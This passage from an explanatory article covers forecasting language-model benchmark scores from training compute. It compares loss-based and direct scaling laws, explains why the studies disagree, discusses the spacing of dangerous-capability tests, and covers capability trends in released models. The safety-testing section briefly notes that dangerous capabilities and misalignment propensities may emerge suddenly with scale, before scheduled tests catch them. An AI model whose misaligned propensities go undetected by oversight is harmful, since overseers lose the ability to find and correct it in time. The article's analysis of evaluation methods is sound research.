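The forecasts of both models' scores were within about 2 points on four of eight benchmarks, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low.

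#### How errors pass from loss to score

An error in the loss forecast matters more where the S-curve is steep. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted score by 2.3 points at the steepest part of the published curve. The same error changes the predicted MMLU score by 0.9 points.

The two steps' errors can add up or offset each other. When Bhagia and colleagues gave the S-curve the 7-billion-parameter model's true loss, it missed the model's ARC-Challenge score by 7.6%, and the full forecast missed by 16.9%. On WinoGrande, a noisier benchmark that they left out of the main eight, the S-curve alone missed by 23.7% but the full forecast missed by only 8.9%. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that both steps were accurate.

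Using ordinary loss on web text instead of loss on the answers lowered the average error to about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred answer loss because it predicted MMLU and HellaSwag better, and those benchmarks have by far the most questions and so the least noise.

#### Question formats and training data

For those forecasts, the researchers compared the model's loss on each full answer. If the prompt instead lists the options and the model must reply with a letter, models score at chance until they have several billion parameters. To forecast MMLU in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the first half of the smaller target model's training and the first quarter of the larger one's. The errors were below half a point, but using those checkpoints gave up most of the saving in compute.

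In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) list the options in the prompt and measure the probability of the letter and answer text together, a compromise between scoring either one alone. Scale explained 61% of the variation in this measure, compared with 28% for letters alone and 68% for answer text alone. The best model's accuracy was 81.3%, almost the same as the 82.0% with letters alone and far above the 57.7% with answer text alone. Choosing the format before training the ladder takes no extra compute and may help more than an extra run.

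Every two-step forecast also assumes that loss contains all the relevant information about scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual version for high bias, because it assumes that average loss is sufficient and that a logistic curve connects it to the score. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal ability when the training data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a counterexample in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks. A developer who changes the data mixture between the ladder and the target therefore has less reason to trust the second step.

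### Direct forecasts from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the detour through loss is unnecessary. They use the second formula from the earlier example,

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The law has only two constants for each benchmark. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs at 20 tokens per parameter, between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The held-out models used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of these.

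The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 for two-step forecasts that used a straight line in the second step and 4.7 for those that used an S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding across the two steps. Compounding may explain part of the gap, but the two-step formulas also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average, so their shapes may have suited these benchmarks less well.

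Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about direct forecasts. When they combined their two steps into one formula, average errors exceeded 30 points. They fitted its seven constants to 16 finished runs, without the checkpoints they had used in the second step. For one benchmark, the fitted score didn't depend on model size. Krajewski and colleagues estimated two constants from a much longer ladder. They also tested a four-constant law for different ratios of tokens to parameters. Its error on held-out runs was 1.8 points, so the direct method does not require every run to use the same ratio.

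The extrapolation distances differ even more. The OLMo targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on their ladder. Krajewski and colleagues' law succeeded at 6.7 times, but that doesn't show it would have worked at the OLMo distances. Their comparison also doesn't show that two-step forecasts fail when checkpoints are plentiful and runs are few.

They also left out runs less than 5 points above chance because small scores were too noisy. This fits the p(1 − p) rule, but it means the method only uses runs from after scores have begun to rise. They found that reliable extrapolation required a minimum amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Reliable extrapolation also depended on the training data, since models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and maths.

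### Why the studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the most pessimistic account in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Scores were close to linear in a transformed loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

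Gadre and colleagues had used the same experiments to predict average error to within 1 point for a model trained with 20 times the compute of the runs they fitted. They averaged over 17 of the 46 tasks, chosen because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Averaging reduces noise, and the selection left out tasks on which these small models were still near chance. Fitting the law for error also required adding a 1.4-billion-parameter run, so it took about 11 times as much compute as fitting the law for loss.

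| Study | What it predicted or fitted | Distance beyond the largest fitted run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight multiple-choice tasks separately | About 80 and 200 times the compute | Average error about 4 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Tasks separately, using runs above chance | Up to 6.7 times | Average error 1.5 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 selected tasks | About 24 times | Error below 1 point |
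| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 46 tasks separately | No forecast, only the shape of the trend | 39% close to linear |

The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that showed one kind of trend in one set of experiments, not the share that can be forecast. A sudden rise fits an S-curve better than a line, and a ladder that covers the rise could still support a forecast. Tasks whose scores fall with scale are a more serious problem, because the logistic curve and Krajewski and colleagues' law can only rise.

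Whether a task appears to follow a scaling trend can depend on the measure and the range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from DataDecide. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ had no visible trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's results. Held and colleagues likewise attribute much of the erratic behaviour in earlier studies to prompt formats and measures.

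Even changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on programming code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

A developer who only needs to choose between datasets can avoid much of the difficulty of extrapolation. In DataDecide, comparing models of one small size, such as 150 million parameters, picked the better dataset for the 1-billion-parameter target about 80% of the time. None of eight scaling-law methods gave better decisions for the same compute. A comparison at one size doesn't amplify noise the way extrapolating a line does, and errors that affect every dataset equally cancel out. But it can't predict when one dataset will overtake another at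 a larger scale.

### Safety tests at fixed intervals of scale

Companies also test for dangerous capabilities, and the spacing of those tests matters as much as the forecast. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, tied the timing of tests partly to multiples of effective compute. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method also counts as an increase in scale.

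Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on Risk Reports and includes provisions for their timing and external review.

A fixed multiple guarantees early warning only if there is a limit on how fast a capability can appear. Suppose a model scores 2% on a dangerous task and the score follows a logistic curve. The table gives the score at the next test for three spacings and three speeds.

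| Next test after | Rise from 10% to 90% takes about 160× compute | About 8× | About 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× compute | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| 4× compute | 6% | 29% | 89% |
| 10× compute | 13% | 75% | Nearly 100% |

To catch the slowest of these capabilities before it passes 10%, the company could wait until compute had grown by a factor of seven. To catch the fastest, it would have to test again after compute had grown by a factor of about 1.5. The required limit on steepness serves the same purpose as Huber's limit on a derivative. Earlier tests cannot establish the steepness limit for a capability that has not yet appeared.

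The steepness measured on past benchmarks may underestimate how sharply performance on a single dangerous task rises. A benchmark averages many questions that models learn to answer at different scales, which spreads out the rise, while a single task may go from failure to success over a much shorter range of scales. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

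Running only a few attempts per test makes the problem worse. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws*, one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. Ten attempts would cost $30,000 to $50,000, and if all ten failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A company could therefore miss that a model's success rate is already well above 2%, and start counting towards the next test from the wrong point.

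Hints that start a model partway through a successful attack might let testers see progress before the model can complete the whole task. The Stanford researchers who developed the method suggest using it for agent tests but have not tried it on safety evaluations. Tests run at multiples of pretraining compute can also miss changes from later training. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and similar stages can change the scores that their pretraining laws predict.

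### Trends across released models

Outside researchers usually have no ladder, so they must use the models that companies release, which differ in data, architecture and later training as well as scale. But they can choose the tests, and the p(1 − p) rule applies to that choice too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. A model's expected score is a logistic function of the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with that difference multiplied by a slope specific to the benchmark. A benchmark gives the most information about models whose capability is close to its difficulty, so tracking a trend over a long period requires harder benchmarks as models improve.

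METR, which evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The analyst can't choose the next model's scale but can add longer tasks around its expected time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

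*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) had fitted an S-curve to METR's earlier data. Its forecast nearly matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off while the exponential kept rising. The paper chose the S-curve because it had the smallest error on existing models of the three forms compared. That comparison gave little evidence about which curve would be right after they diverged, and METR's November figures show continued rapid growth rather than the predicted plateau. The two sets of figures are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed.

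A developer with a compute ladder could have looked for a run on which the two formulas gave different predictions, but analysts of released models had to wait for companies to build such a model. These analysts also plot their trend against date, so extending it assumes that spending, algorithms and training methods will keep improving together. A compute ladder with a fixed recipe separates the effect of scale from the effects of algorithms and training methods, but it can't predict a new training method.

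Scores become less informative when models answer nearly every question correctly, just as they do when models answer almost none correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked for information in the correct answers themselves. Judges compared pairs of transcripts from different models, and the researchers combined these comparisons with the known capabilities of older models to estimate those of 16 newer ones. This was the most accurate of the four methods they tried, and it usually improved when the judges saw more questions and more reference models.
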